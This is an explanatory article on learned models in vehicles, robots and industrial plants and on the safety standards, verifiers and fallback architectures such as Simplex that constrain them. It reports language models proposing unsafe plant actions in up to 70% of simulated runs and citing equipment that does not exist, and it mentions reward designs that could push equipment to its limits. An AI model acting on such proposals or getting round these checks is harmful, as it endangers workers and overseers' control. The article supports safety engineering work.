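In September 2026, Tesla began to give FSD, a learned system that had relied on a human driver as its safeguard, a safety function of its own. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi will be a 24/7 service* (2026) describes an update that lets FSD take over from someone who is driving manually if the car detects an imminent collision and emergency braking may not be enough. FSD can then steer, brake and accelerate, and may change lanes or move onto the shoulder. Ordinary emergency braking mostly slows the car in a straight line. The new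 feature can avoid crashes that braking can't, but a false alarm could now cause a sudden swerve instead of a sudden stop.

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in which nobody supervises from the driver's seat, so it lacks the safeguard on which the European submission mostly relies. By the end of September 2026 its cars had driven nearly 2 million miles this way, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, opened to the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on November 19, as Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports.

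The service area remains one fixed limit. Tesla's robotaxis operate in parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads, and largely avoid highways and the more complex parts of each city, according to UA.News. The software can check the car's position against this boundary deterministically. The boundary reduces the variety of situations the network has to handle but doesn't affect what the network does inside it. The service isn't fully driverless in the San Francisco Bay Area, where California requires a safety driver in every car.

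NVIDIA uses a third arrangement in the driving software it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end network does the core driving, while a separate safety system written in conventional code runs in parallel and provides guardrails. This is closer to a traditional trip than Waymo's validation layer is, provided that the safety system perceives the road independently of the network it checks.

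### How a robot model turns images and words into motion

Factory robots have mostly repeated preprogrammed movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. *Vision-language-action models are the next leap in autonomous robotics* (Shinde, 2026) contrasts VLAs with older robot software, which, like older driving software, used hand-built rules to join separate parts for perception, planning and control. The model now decides how to carry out a task: which object the words refer to, where to grip it and what path the hand should follow.

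Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put the apple in the bowl. The model converts small patches of the camera image and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers. A large network, usually already trained on images and text from the internet, then processes them together. Because of this earlier training, the robot may be able to pick out an apple even if none appeared in its movement training. Up to this point, a VLA resembles a chatbot that answers questions about pictures. Developers get movements out of it in two main ways.

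RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, produces robot movements as tokens, the units in which a language model generates text. Its developers divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and assigned a token to each step. The model produces eight tokens at a time. One indicates whether the task is finished, three give the change in the hand's position, three give the change in its orientation, and one sets the gripper. If the hand may move up to 10 cm in either direction at a time, each step is about 0.8 mm. Software converts the tokens back into distances and angles, the arm moves, and the camera takes a new picture for the next round.

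The tokens cover a fixed range, which limits how far the robot can move in one round. No token stands for a movement of 50 cm, so the model cannot command one, whatever its error. The robot can still move 50 cm in five rounds of 10 cm, so the limit slows a mistake but does not prevent it. The largest version of RT-2 completed only one to three rounds a second, which is too slow to catch a slipping object.

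Other VLAs generate continuous values. The network starts with a list of random numbers that represents a short movement, perhaps the positions of every joint over the next second. Given the image and the instruction, it computes how to make the list more like the movements in its training data, and repeats this a few times until the movement is smooth. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 works this way. The method helps when there is more than one good movement. If people in the training data sometimes reached around a cup on the left and sometimes on the right, a network trained to output the average would drive the hand into the cup. A network that starts from random numbers produces a movement around one side or the other. The random start also means that the robot may take different paths on two runs from an identical picture.

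Generating a whole stretch of movement at once makes the motion faster and smoother, but the robot may carry out part of it before the model processes a new image. A person who reaches into the workspace just after an image is taken won't affect the movement until the model generates the next stretch. Helix, a model by the humanoid robot company Figure AI, reduces this delay by using two networks. According to Shinde, a large one interprets the scene and the task, and a small, fast one converts the large one's internal output into continuous control signals for the arms, torso and fingers. Figure says the large network runs 7 to 9 times a second and the small one 200 times a second.

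### What the robot's own controller still limits

Neither kind of VLA usually sets the current in the motors. If the model outputs a hand position rather than joint angles, conventional software calculates the angles that would put the hand there. The robot's controller then compares each joint's actual angle with the commanded one, often around a thousand times a second, and adjusts the motor to reduce the difference.

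This controller can enforce limits whatever the source of the command. It can reject an angle beyond a joint's range, cap the speed and motor torque, and stop the arm if the force on a joint is much higher than expected, which usually means the arm has hit something. Many industrial arms also have a separate safety controller, which can slow or stop the arm when a laser scanner detects a person nearby, or keep the hand out of a forbidden region. The emergency stop works as before.

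All of these limits restrict angles, speeds, forces and positions, and none depends on what the robot is handling or why. An arm that moves slowly and gently can still pour boiling water onto someone's hand or put a cleaning product in the soup. In older factory cells, a programmer prevented such mistakes by specifying every movement, and a fence kept people out. With a VLA in a kitchen or warehouse, the model chooses the object and the action. Force limits still make many collisions harmless, but they cover a smaller share of what can go wrong.

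Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are mostly used in demonstrations and pilots. NVIDIA has shown GR00T N1 handling objects with both hands on real humanoid hardware. Shinde, though enthusiastic about the technology, warns that VLAs can be brittle when the lighting changes, the scene is cluttered or the sensors are noisy, and that the field has no widely accepted tests for comparing them. Without such tests, buyers lack even a figure comparable to Anthropic's 17%.

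### Reinforcement learning in cooling systems and a distillation column

Most industrial plants have several layers of control. At the bottom, a controller holds a temperature, pressure or flow near its target value, called the setpoint. The standard type, a PID controller, adjusts a valve or heater according to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Above this layer, operators or optimisation software choose the setpoints. Trips and interlocks are separate from both layers and act only when something goes wrong. Plants have mostly used learned models to choose setpoints.

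The best-known early case is the cooling of Google's data centres. From 2016, neural networks developed with Google's sister company DeepMind recommended settings to the operators, who decided whether to apply them. In 2018 the companies let the system apply its settings directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination that would use the least energy within safety constraints set by the operators. The local control system checked the settings again before applying them. If they failed the check, or an operator intervened, the plant returned to its ordinary control rules. A later trial used reinforcement learning to control the cooling systems of two commercial sites, and saved about 9% of the energy at one and 13% at the other.

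A distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, is harder to control because each change takes time to work through the column and affects several measurements at once. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement-learning program run one at a chemical plant for 35 days. The program adjusted valves that operators had previously set by hand because conventional controllers had failed to control them. This gave it more direct control than Google's system, which changed only setpoints. The plant's owner adopted the program permanently in 2023.

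Few plants have followed. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, attribute this to several difficulties. Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of trials, and a program trained for one plant generally doesn't work in another. Engineers also have to design the reward carefully, because a program rewarded only for saving energy might learn to run the equipment as close to its limits as the rules allow. Since nobody will let a program learn by trial and error on a live reactor, each plant needs an accurate simulator first.

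### Language models that plan a plant's recovery

Engineers can describe a plant's equipment to a language model in a prompt, so the model needs no training on that plant. Researchers have therefore tried using these models to handle faults, which are too rare and varied for reinforcement learning and which operators often have to deal with while many alarms are going off.

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) represents a plant as a finite state machine, which lists the plant's possible modes, such as filling, heating or draining, and the permitted transitions between them. After a fault, a language model proposes a sequence of transitions to return the plant to normal operation. A simulator runs the sequence, and a rule-based check tests it for violations. If the check finds one, the model receives an error report and tries again. If the model runs out of attempts,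 control passes to a conservative fallback program or a human operator.

The test used 180 randomly generated state machines with between 4 and 25 states. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid path in every case within five corrections, and open-source models did worse. The 100% success rate is for the model and the checker combined, because the checker caught invalid proposals along the way. A path counts as valid if it follows the listed transitions, so it could still cause harm if an engineer left out a dangerous condition when drawing up the state machine.

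The test also doesn't show that the task needs a language model. Every state and transition is listed, so an ordinary path-finding program would solve all 180 machines on its first attempt. There is a stronger case for using a language model in the step before, to work out which transitions a fault has made unusable. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) argues for this use because the meaning of a fault is often expressed in words, and engineers can't list every possible description in advance.

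Vyas and Mercangöz also let the model control a small laboratory device with two heaters. When the researchers disturbed one side, the model held the average temperature about as well as a PID controller. Without the correction loop, it did much worse. Some of its errors came from ignoring instructions and others from crude approximations of the heating equations. Matching a PID controller is a modest result because PID controllers are far cheaper and their behaviour is well understood, and later designs have tended to leave that job to them. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* describes one pattern in which the language model changes only a few setpoints, in fixed increments within fixed ranges, while the PID loops keep running underneath.

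Vyas and colleagues added stricter checks in June 2026. Their system first retrieves the relevant facts about the plant from a database that links each piece of equipment to its faults, limits and interlocks. The language model then proposes a recovery, and ordinary code checks the proposal against the interlocks, the permitted operating ranges and a simulation of the process before any command reaches a valve. The system also has a deadline, because a correct plan is useless if it arrives after the reactor has overheated. If no plan has passed the checks by then, a separate safety system carries out a fail-safe procedure. The researchers tested the system only in simulation, on a mixing unit and a stirred reactor.

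### How much damage a wrong setpoint can do

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs from several fields in which a language model supervises a fast controller, and describes them mathematically. The model changes a setting every few seconds or minutes, and the controller acts on the latest setting in between. If the model times out, the controller keeps the previous setting. If the model's setting differs from the ideal one by δ, the error changes the controller's output by at most L × |δ|, where L is the most the output can change per unit change in the setting.

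In a simple heater, the steam valve might open by 2 percentage points for each degree the temperature is below the setpoint. If the model chooses a setpoint 5 degrees too high, the valve will open at most 10 points too far, and an engineer can work out whether the vessel tolerates that.

Nobody can determine the largest possible δ from the language model itself, since a wrong answer may be off by 5 degrees or by 500. A fixed check can limit it. If the plant accepts only setpoints between 140 and 160 degrees, and the right one lies in that range, the error can't exceed 20 degrees and the valve can't be more than 40 points off. This guarantee depends only on the range and the fast controller, so it would hold even if the setpoints were chosen at random. The language model still affects how well the plant runs. Du and Chan present their version as a design template rather than a theorem, and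 call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

### Checking proposals against the piping diagram

Range limits help little when a model proposes to open or close something. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) describes a system that checks such proposals against the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, the engineering drawing that shows how its vessels, pipes, valves and sensors connect. The language model can only observe the plant and make proposals. Separate programs with fixed rules verify each proposal and carry it out.

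If the model proposes closing a valve, the verifier first looks for the valve's label in the diagram, since language models sometimes name equipment that does not exist. It then checks that the control system can move the valve and that the proposal is consistent with the position the valve takes if it loses power. Finally, it traces the pipes in the diagram to find what the change would affect downstream. It also has a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

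Across 50 runs in five simulated scenarios, the model proposed something unsafe in 10% to 70% of the runs of each scenario where unsafe proposals occurred. The verifier stopped every proposal that was structurally invalid or on the forbidden list, both in these runs and among 43 proposals that Schall wrote to test it. This is expected, because a fixed rule that looks for a missing label will catch every case where the label is missing. The experiment wasn't designed to measure how many dangerous proposals fall outside the rules. For example, the verifier might pass an instruction to open a real, working valve that is on no forbidden list but holds back a batch that hasn't finished reacting.

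A model that makes unsafe proposals 70% of the time would be unusable as an unchecked controller. Even with the verifier, it would do little useful work in that scenario, because most of its proposals would be blocked.

A model may also lack the authority to make a proposal, even if the proposal is physically sound. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels of authority. An advisory model may explain a fault and recommend checks. A supervised model may propose limited corrections, which a person must approve. A constrained autonomous model may act within a predefined set of actions and operating ranges. A model's authority may shrink during an incident, for example when a sensor becomes unreliable, but the model can't gain authority by arguing that the situation requires it. Anthropic applied similar reasoning when it hid the coding agent's explanations from the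 classifier.

ADMITBench scores a model's proposed action separately from its diagnosis. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and then recommend a step that relies on a faulty flow meter or skips a mandatory procedure. Failing any one essential check disqualifies the proposal. So far the benchmark covers two plant types, a stirred reactor and a distillation column. Misra and colleagues state that passing it does not authorize deployment.

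### Commercial products for factories

Automation companies have begun to sell similar systems, though the available descriptions come from the companies themselves. Beckhoff, a German maker of industrial controllers, showed a language model connected to its motion control system at the Hannover trade fair in April 2026. According to Industry EMEA's *Natural Language Control Reaches Industrial Motion Systems* (2026), which relays the company's account, an operator gives a spoken instruction, the model turns it into movement parameters, and a conventional controller calculates the exact trajectory and enforces the timing and safety limits. An earlier demonstration moved small magnetic carriers around a table, and at the fair a robot was to play chess against visitors. The operator no longer has to program the sequence because the model interprets the instruction, as it does in smart-home assistants,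 where the resulting actions involve less physical force.

Siemens' *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer* describes a product that sits between AI models and a plant's programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the computers that operate its machinery. The layer checks every suggestion from the models against the machine's current state, its interlocks, the permissions in force and the plant's own rules before anything reaches a PLC. It also resolves conflicts between AI systems, and engineers test each model update on a virtual version of the plant before it is deployed. Siemens promises that this will make AI "safe, deterministic, and auditable". Deterministic checks do not make the models' suggestions any less variable, however, and a suggestion that satisfies every rule may still be a poor one.

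In both products, as in the research systems, the language model works above the fixed layer, which has final control. Official advice for industrial plants is stricter and advises against letting language models make any safety decisions.

### The three fields compared

| Field and system | Decision that moved | Learned model | What still stands between model and actuators | Status in late 2026 |
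|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: Waymo | Choice of path | Jointly trained driving networks with readable scene descriptions | Validation layer with fixed limits, itself partly learned | Driverless service |
| Vehicles: Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Choice of path and, with exemptions, of speed above the detected limit | End-to-end network | Supervising driver, driver monitoring, emergency braking | In customers' cars |
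| Vehicles: Tesla robotaxi | Choice of path, without a supervising driver in most areas | End-to-end network | Fixed operating zones; emergency systems in the car | Limited driverless service |
| Vehicles: NVIDIA software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA | Core driving | End-to-end network | Parallel classical safety system | In a production car |
| Robots: VLAs such as GR00T N1 and Helix | Which object to handle and how to move | Vision-language-action model | Joint, speed and force limits; emergency stop | Demonstrations and pilots |
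| Plants: Google data-centre cooling | Cooling settings | Neural networks that predict energy use | Safety constraints, local verification, return to ordinary rules | In service since 2018 |
| Plants: Yokogawa and JSR column | Valve positions | Reinforcement learning | The plant's conventional control and safety systems | 35-day trial in 2022, adopted in 2023 |
| Plants: recovery planning by Vyas and colleagues | Recovery steps and setpoints | Language model | Checks on interlocks, ranges and simulated results; fail-safe after a deadline | Simulation |
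| Plants: diagram checks by Schall | Proposed corrective actions | Language model | Fixed verifier and separate execution program | Simulation |
| Factories: Beckhoff | Meaning of a spoken instruction | Language model | Conventional motion controller | Trade-fair demonstration |
| Factories: Siemens | Suggested machine operations | Any connected AI model | Checks on machine state, interlocks and permissions | Vendor's product description |

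## The case for keeping learned components out of safety functions

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with trips, interlocks, emergency stops and other safety functions. Many of its practitioners would let a learned model help run a plant, but would not use one in the function that protects people when something goes wrong. They argue that protection should be independent of control, whatever technology it uses. They also argue that engineers should rely on a protective component only if they can check its behaviour against a specification, which a learned component does not have.

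### Independence and specification

A protection system has to work when the control system fails, so the same fault must not disable both. Suppose a plant's control system lets the pressure rise too high once a year, and the trip fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the vessel is left unprotected about once in 1,000 years. But if one time in ten the fault that causes the high pressure also disables the trip, perhaps because both systems read the same stuck pressure sensor, the vessel is left unprotected about once in ten years. Reducing the trip's 1 in 1,000 failure rate would hardly lengthen that interval.

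IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for process plants, therefore requires the safety system to be separate enough from ordinary control that a control fault cannot compromise it. Engineers who want one device to do both jobs must show by analysis that the remaining risk is acceptable. The same reasoning counts against a car that relies on one camera network for both driving and emergency braking. Because a learned trip function with its own sensors and computer is separate from ordinary control, the case against it rests on specification instead.

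IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, lets engineers claim the target failure rate for a safety function if they have met all of the standard's requirements, even though they generally cannot calculate the rate of design errors. For software, a safety integrity level (SIL) is therefore a judgement, based on industry experience, that a program specified, written and tested as prescribed will be reliable enough. If a component can't go through that process, its makers have no basis for claiming the target rate, however well it performs in trials.

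Learned components fail at the first step, specification. *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a leaflet from the IET, a British engineering institution, states that AI software is too complex to have detailed requirements that it can be verified against. *Safety critical neural networks* (Morgan and Austin, 1995) had already made a similar complaint, that neural networks lacked "rigid" methods of specification, meaning methods that leave no room for misinterpretation.

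Later steps depend on the missing specification. Engineers normally list the ways each part can fail, trace the consequences, and estimate how many of the failures automatic diagnosis would catch. They can do this for a valve, which can stick open, stick closed or leak, but nobody can list the images that a pedestrian detector will misread. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) makes this point about ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, whose failure analyses assume that software behaves predictably.

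Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist who follows the standards work closely, writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. In a mailing-list post, *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he added that nobody he knew on the revision of IEC 61508 saw any way for a deep neural network to meet part 3, which covers software.

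The same post rejects safety code written by a language model, because part 3 has more than 50 documentation requirements that a model could only appear to have met. This objection is weaker because ordinary code is readable whoever wrote it. Engineers could review the code, test it against a specification and write the documents themselves, which they can't do for a network's parameters.

The argument shows that the standard's methods cannot produce the required evidence for a network, but it leaves open whether a network fails more often than the relay or operator it would replace. Statistical evidence could in principle supply what is missing, but Ladkin calls its use for safety-related software controversial.

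### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is the best-known example of protection that lost its independence. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment it produced a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays it produced a much stronger beam, which struck a metal target and then passed through a filter that absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam might come on without the target and filter in place.

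In the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20, software only made the machines more convenient to operate, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored electron-beam scanning, and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. AECL did not duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software for the same functions, including checking that the turntable was in the right position.

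The software failed in at least two ways. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a change made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The error gave two patients at the clinic fatal overdoses.

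An error in the turntable check caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program used a variable to record whether the check was necessary, with zero meaning it was not. Instead of setting the variable to a fixed value, the program added one to it on every pass. The variable could hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments, and the beam came on with the turntable out of position.

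The Therac-20's software contained the same editing error as the Therac-25's, but when operators triggered it, protective circuits shut the machine down. Staff at a Chicago hospital noticed blown fuses, and nobody was hurt.

*The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that AECL's first safety analysis left out software errors, although safety depended almost entirely on the software. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, and Leveson and Turner could find no justification for that figure.

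After the accidents, AECL added, among other changes, a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner call it an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The circuit works whatever caused the excess radiation, so its designers did not need to find every remaining error in the program.

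The Therac-25 ran an ordinary program, and investigators found its errors by reading the code. The case is therefore strong evidence for independence but little evidence about learned components in particular. Leveson and Turner also consider it unusual, because most computer-related accidents result from faulty requirements, such as an overlooked condition, rather than coding errors. This complicates the argument from specification, because testing against a written specification can't reveal that the specification is wrong.

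The industry did not return to pure hardware either. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective published thirty years later, Leveson writes that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them. Functional-safety engineers accept software in a safety function if its developers have followed the standard, but reject components whose developers cannot follow it.

### The December 2025 guidance for industrial plants

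In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and devices that control physical processes. The guidance warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and may invent false information. It concludes that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

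The agencies sort uses of AI by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a company's equipment and networks into levels.

| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI that the guidance lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
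| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Models that spot early signs of equipment faults and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predictive maintenance and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant data |

In the table, language models appear only at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The recovery planners and spoken-command systems in the previous section connect them much closer to the machinery. The table describes typical uses and does not prohibit others, but those designs go far beyond what the agencies regard as normal.

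The agencies share the functional-safety engineers' view of language models, but their guidance is less strict about smaller models and does not exclude every learned component. The table lists maintaining a known safe state at level 1, which is close to the definition of a safety function. The agencies also expect that some software safety thresholds may shift from fixed setpoints to the detection of more complicated anomalies as plants gain experience.

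CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe mechanism that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Plant owners should decide in advance how far performance may fall before this happens. They should also limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Switching back to manual control helps only if operators still know how to run the plant, so the agencies recommend that staff keep practising manual operation.

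All of this advice is voluntary. The agencies specialise mainly in cybersecurity, and they support their warning about language models with general reasoning, not measured failure rates. In Schall's experiments, a model sometimes proposed unsafe actions, which is consistent with the warning, but the plant was simulated.

### How the standards stand in December 2026

The 2010 second edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. Voting on the final text of the third edition closed on November 13, 2026, but IEC (2026) lists that edition as in development. The 61508 Association expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

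The new edition takes its approach to AI from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report classifies an AI component by its role, which it calls the usage level, and by how well existing methods can handle the technology.

| Usage level | Role of the AI component |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically |
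| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automatic decisions, as in diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system, with or without automatic decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly, for instance by causing more demands |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

A neural network that replaced the pressure trip would be at level A1. A program that chooses a plant's setpoints would usually be at level C, since a bad choice may cause the trip to act more often.

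The report also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology does not fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods to compensate. For class III, they know of no sufficient set of methods. A simple learned model with few inputs might be in class I or II. A language model that decided when to shut down a reactor would be hard to place in any class but III.

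TR 5469 contains no requirements, but Ladkin notes that courts may still treat such a report as evidence of good practice. Ladkin also criticises the report for describing AI too narrowly, as a model that other software consults for something like a prediction. That description does not fit the adaptive flight controls NASA tested on a modified F-15, in which a neural network directly altered the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces.

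Under the 2025 draft of the third edition, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft offers no route for class III software, but it does allow a SIL for the hardware that runs such software. Buyers could easily misread that rating, because a "SIL 3" computer may run a network that has no integrity level.

TS 22440 is meant to supply the requirements that TR 5469 lacks. Its first part covers using AI inside safety functions, using conventional safety functions to guard AI systems, and using AI to develop safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. But the document was still unfinished as the vote on the new edition approached. The comment period on the committee draft of its third part, which contains worked examples, closed in April, according to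 ISO/IEC, and Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), a consultancy's announcement of a June 30 webinar, still describes a draft. Until TS 22440 is published, a company with a class II component has no complete international standard of this kind to follow.

Carmakers have had more guidance since December 2024, when ISO published PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and requires evidence about the training data, the model's intended operating conditions, and how safely the model performs across a representative range of those conditions. In effect, carmakers can use this evidence where the traditional kind is unavailable.

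### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, permits learned safety functions but makes them harder to sell. Manufacturers may assess the compliance of most machinery themselves, but an outside body must assess any safety component that has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The control system of a machine with such a component must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

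This rule clearly covers a network that keeps learning in use. The wording is less clear about a network whose parameters the manufacturer froze before sale, but freezing them does not supply the missing specification. The outside assessors will also need criteria, many of which TS 22440 was supposed to provide.

The EU's AI Act classifies many AI systems used as safety components as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and demonstrate accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products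 that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Neither the standards nor EU law bans learned components from safety functions outright. For now, their main effect is that a manufacturer who wants to use one has to persuade an assessor, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

### Hazards that only a learned component can recognise

A trip can act only on what a sensor measures. That is enough for pressure or temperature, but no simple measurement shows that a person is standing where nobody should be. A light curtain or laser scanner detects that something has entered a zone but cannot tell a worker from a pallet. This does not matter in a fenced robot cell, where the robot can stop for anything, but a truck in a busy warehouse would get little work done if it stopped for every object.

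In an example from NVIDIA, an autonomous forklift crawls or stops while loading a trailer because its own sensors mistake the cargo and trailer walls for obstacles. NVIDIA's Halos design adds cameras around the loading area and a neural network that detects and tracks people. The network's output goes to a program with a fixed set of states and transitions, which runs on an isolated processor. This program mutes the forklift's onboard safety system while the forklift is in the trailer and the network detects no worker in the loading area. It turns the system back on when a worker enters. A monitor also checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, and restores the onboard protection if it detects any of these.

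NVIDIA presents this as both safer and faster than onboard sensors alone. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept, and the isolated processor is suitable for functions up to SIL 3. But the processor's rating does not cover the network. If the network misses a worker in an ordinary, well-lit image, the monitor has nothing unusual to detect, and the fixed program will follow its rules correctly and leave the protection off.

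Muting is an established practice. Factories, for example, briefly mute a light curtain to let a pallet through. The sensors that trigger the muting become part of the safety function and must meet its requirements. By that reasoning, NVIDIA's network is also part of the forklift's safety function, even though a fixed program makes the final decision.

Those who would keep learned components out could instead fence this warehouse's loading area and fit a gate with an interlock that stops the forklift when someone opens it. They could also use the cameras only to order extra stops. Suppose the forklift's own scanner fails to stop it for 1 person in 1,000, and the network misses 1 in 20. If either can stop the forklift, the pair fails for no more than 1 person in 1,000, however bad the network is. If the network can mute the scanner, the pair fails for about 1 in 20. The stricter arrangement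 would leave loading slow, which is the problem that led NVIDIA to propose muting.

Leaving out a detector that would have worked can also lead to accidents. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk. He suggests that the engineer may one day have to explain why they did not use AI that would have prevented the accident. Some of his colleagues think that day will never come, while others think it has already come for some simpler applications. In a factory, a camera that can only trigger additional stops would address much of this concern, provided that false alarms do not lead staff to switch it off.

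Public roads are harder, because nobody can fence pedestrians out, and a car that stopped for every detected object would itself be a hazard. Chambers (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, asked how engineers could protect the public when neural networks were replacing the hand-written code that safety methods had been developed for. Ladkin replied that the standards were not going away and that Chambers was wrong to call the change "inexorable". But a year earlier Ladkin had written that developers use automated vision in self-driving cars because of what it can do, despite the unsolved problem of verifying it. Strictly excluding learned components from safety functions would mean doing without such cars.

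The principle of independence still applies to learned components. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the car's sensors had detected her, but that its software kept reclassifying her during the last five seconds. Uber had disabled the automatic braking system that Volvo built into the car in favour of its own, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

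## The case for letting learned components act inside enforced limits

Many control engineers assume that a learned component will sometimes be wrong, so they would pair every one with a simpler part that can override it before a mistake causes harm. Volvo's braking system could have overridden Uber's experimental software in this way if Uber had left it switched on. If the simpler part always acts in time, the system's safety doesn't depend on the learned component being right.

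Functional-safety engineers can accept the basic design because the part that overrides the network is an ordinary safety function with a specification. The design also includes a method for calculating how much freedom the network can have.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on running machines without endangering the machines. It has an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor that switches between them. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controls are sophisticated programs written for that aircraft, while its secondary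 controls use simpler control laws from the 747.

The monitor switches controllers based on whether the fallback could still recover the machine from its present state, not on whether the advanced controller's commands look sensible. While the machine is well inside the set of states from which the fallback can recover it, the advanced controller runs unrestricted. When the machine nears the edge of that set, the monitor switches to the fallback. It switches back once the machine is comfortably inside again.

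The fallback can perform much worse than the advanced controller, and for some machines it only has to bring them to a stop. The rule works the same way whatever the advanced controller contains, so researchers now apply this 1990s architecture to neural networks. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) treats all such networks as untrustworthy by definition and does not try to verify them.

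### A cart and a wall

Suppose a neural network drives a cart towards a wall. The cart is d metres from the wall, moves at v metres per second and can brake at a metres per second squared, so it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Subtracting this from the distance gives the margin:

h = d − v²/(2a)

The margin h is the gap that would remain if the cart braked fully from now on. As long as h is not negative, full braking will prevent a collision.

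With a = 1 and v = 2, the cart needs 2 metres to stop, so at 3 metres from the wall it has a margin of 1 metre. A Simplex monitor would still let the network hold the cart's speed or even increase it. If the network holds the speed, the cart uses up the margin in half a second. Just before that, the monitor applies the brakes fully, and the cart stops just short of the wall two seconds later. The monitor intervenes as late as it safely can, but then replaces the network's command with full braking.

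A control barrier function avoids the sudden switch by limiting the cart's acceleration at every moment. The limit follows from how fast the margin shrinks. Let u be the acceleration that the network requests, with negative values for braking. At any moment the distance to the wall is falling at a rate of v, and the stopping distance is changing at a rate of vu/a. The margin therefore changes at this rate:

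−v − vu/a = −v(1 + u/a)

If the cart holds its speed, the margin shrinks by v metres per second. If it brakes fully (u = −a), the margin stays the same because the cart uses exactly the distance set aside for stopping.

The barrier rule lets the margin shrink only in proportion to what is left of it, at a rate of at most kh, where k is a positive number that the engineers choose. This means that −v(1 + u/a) must be at least −kh. Solving for u gives the limit:

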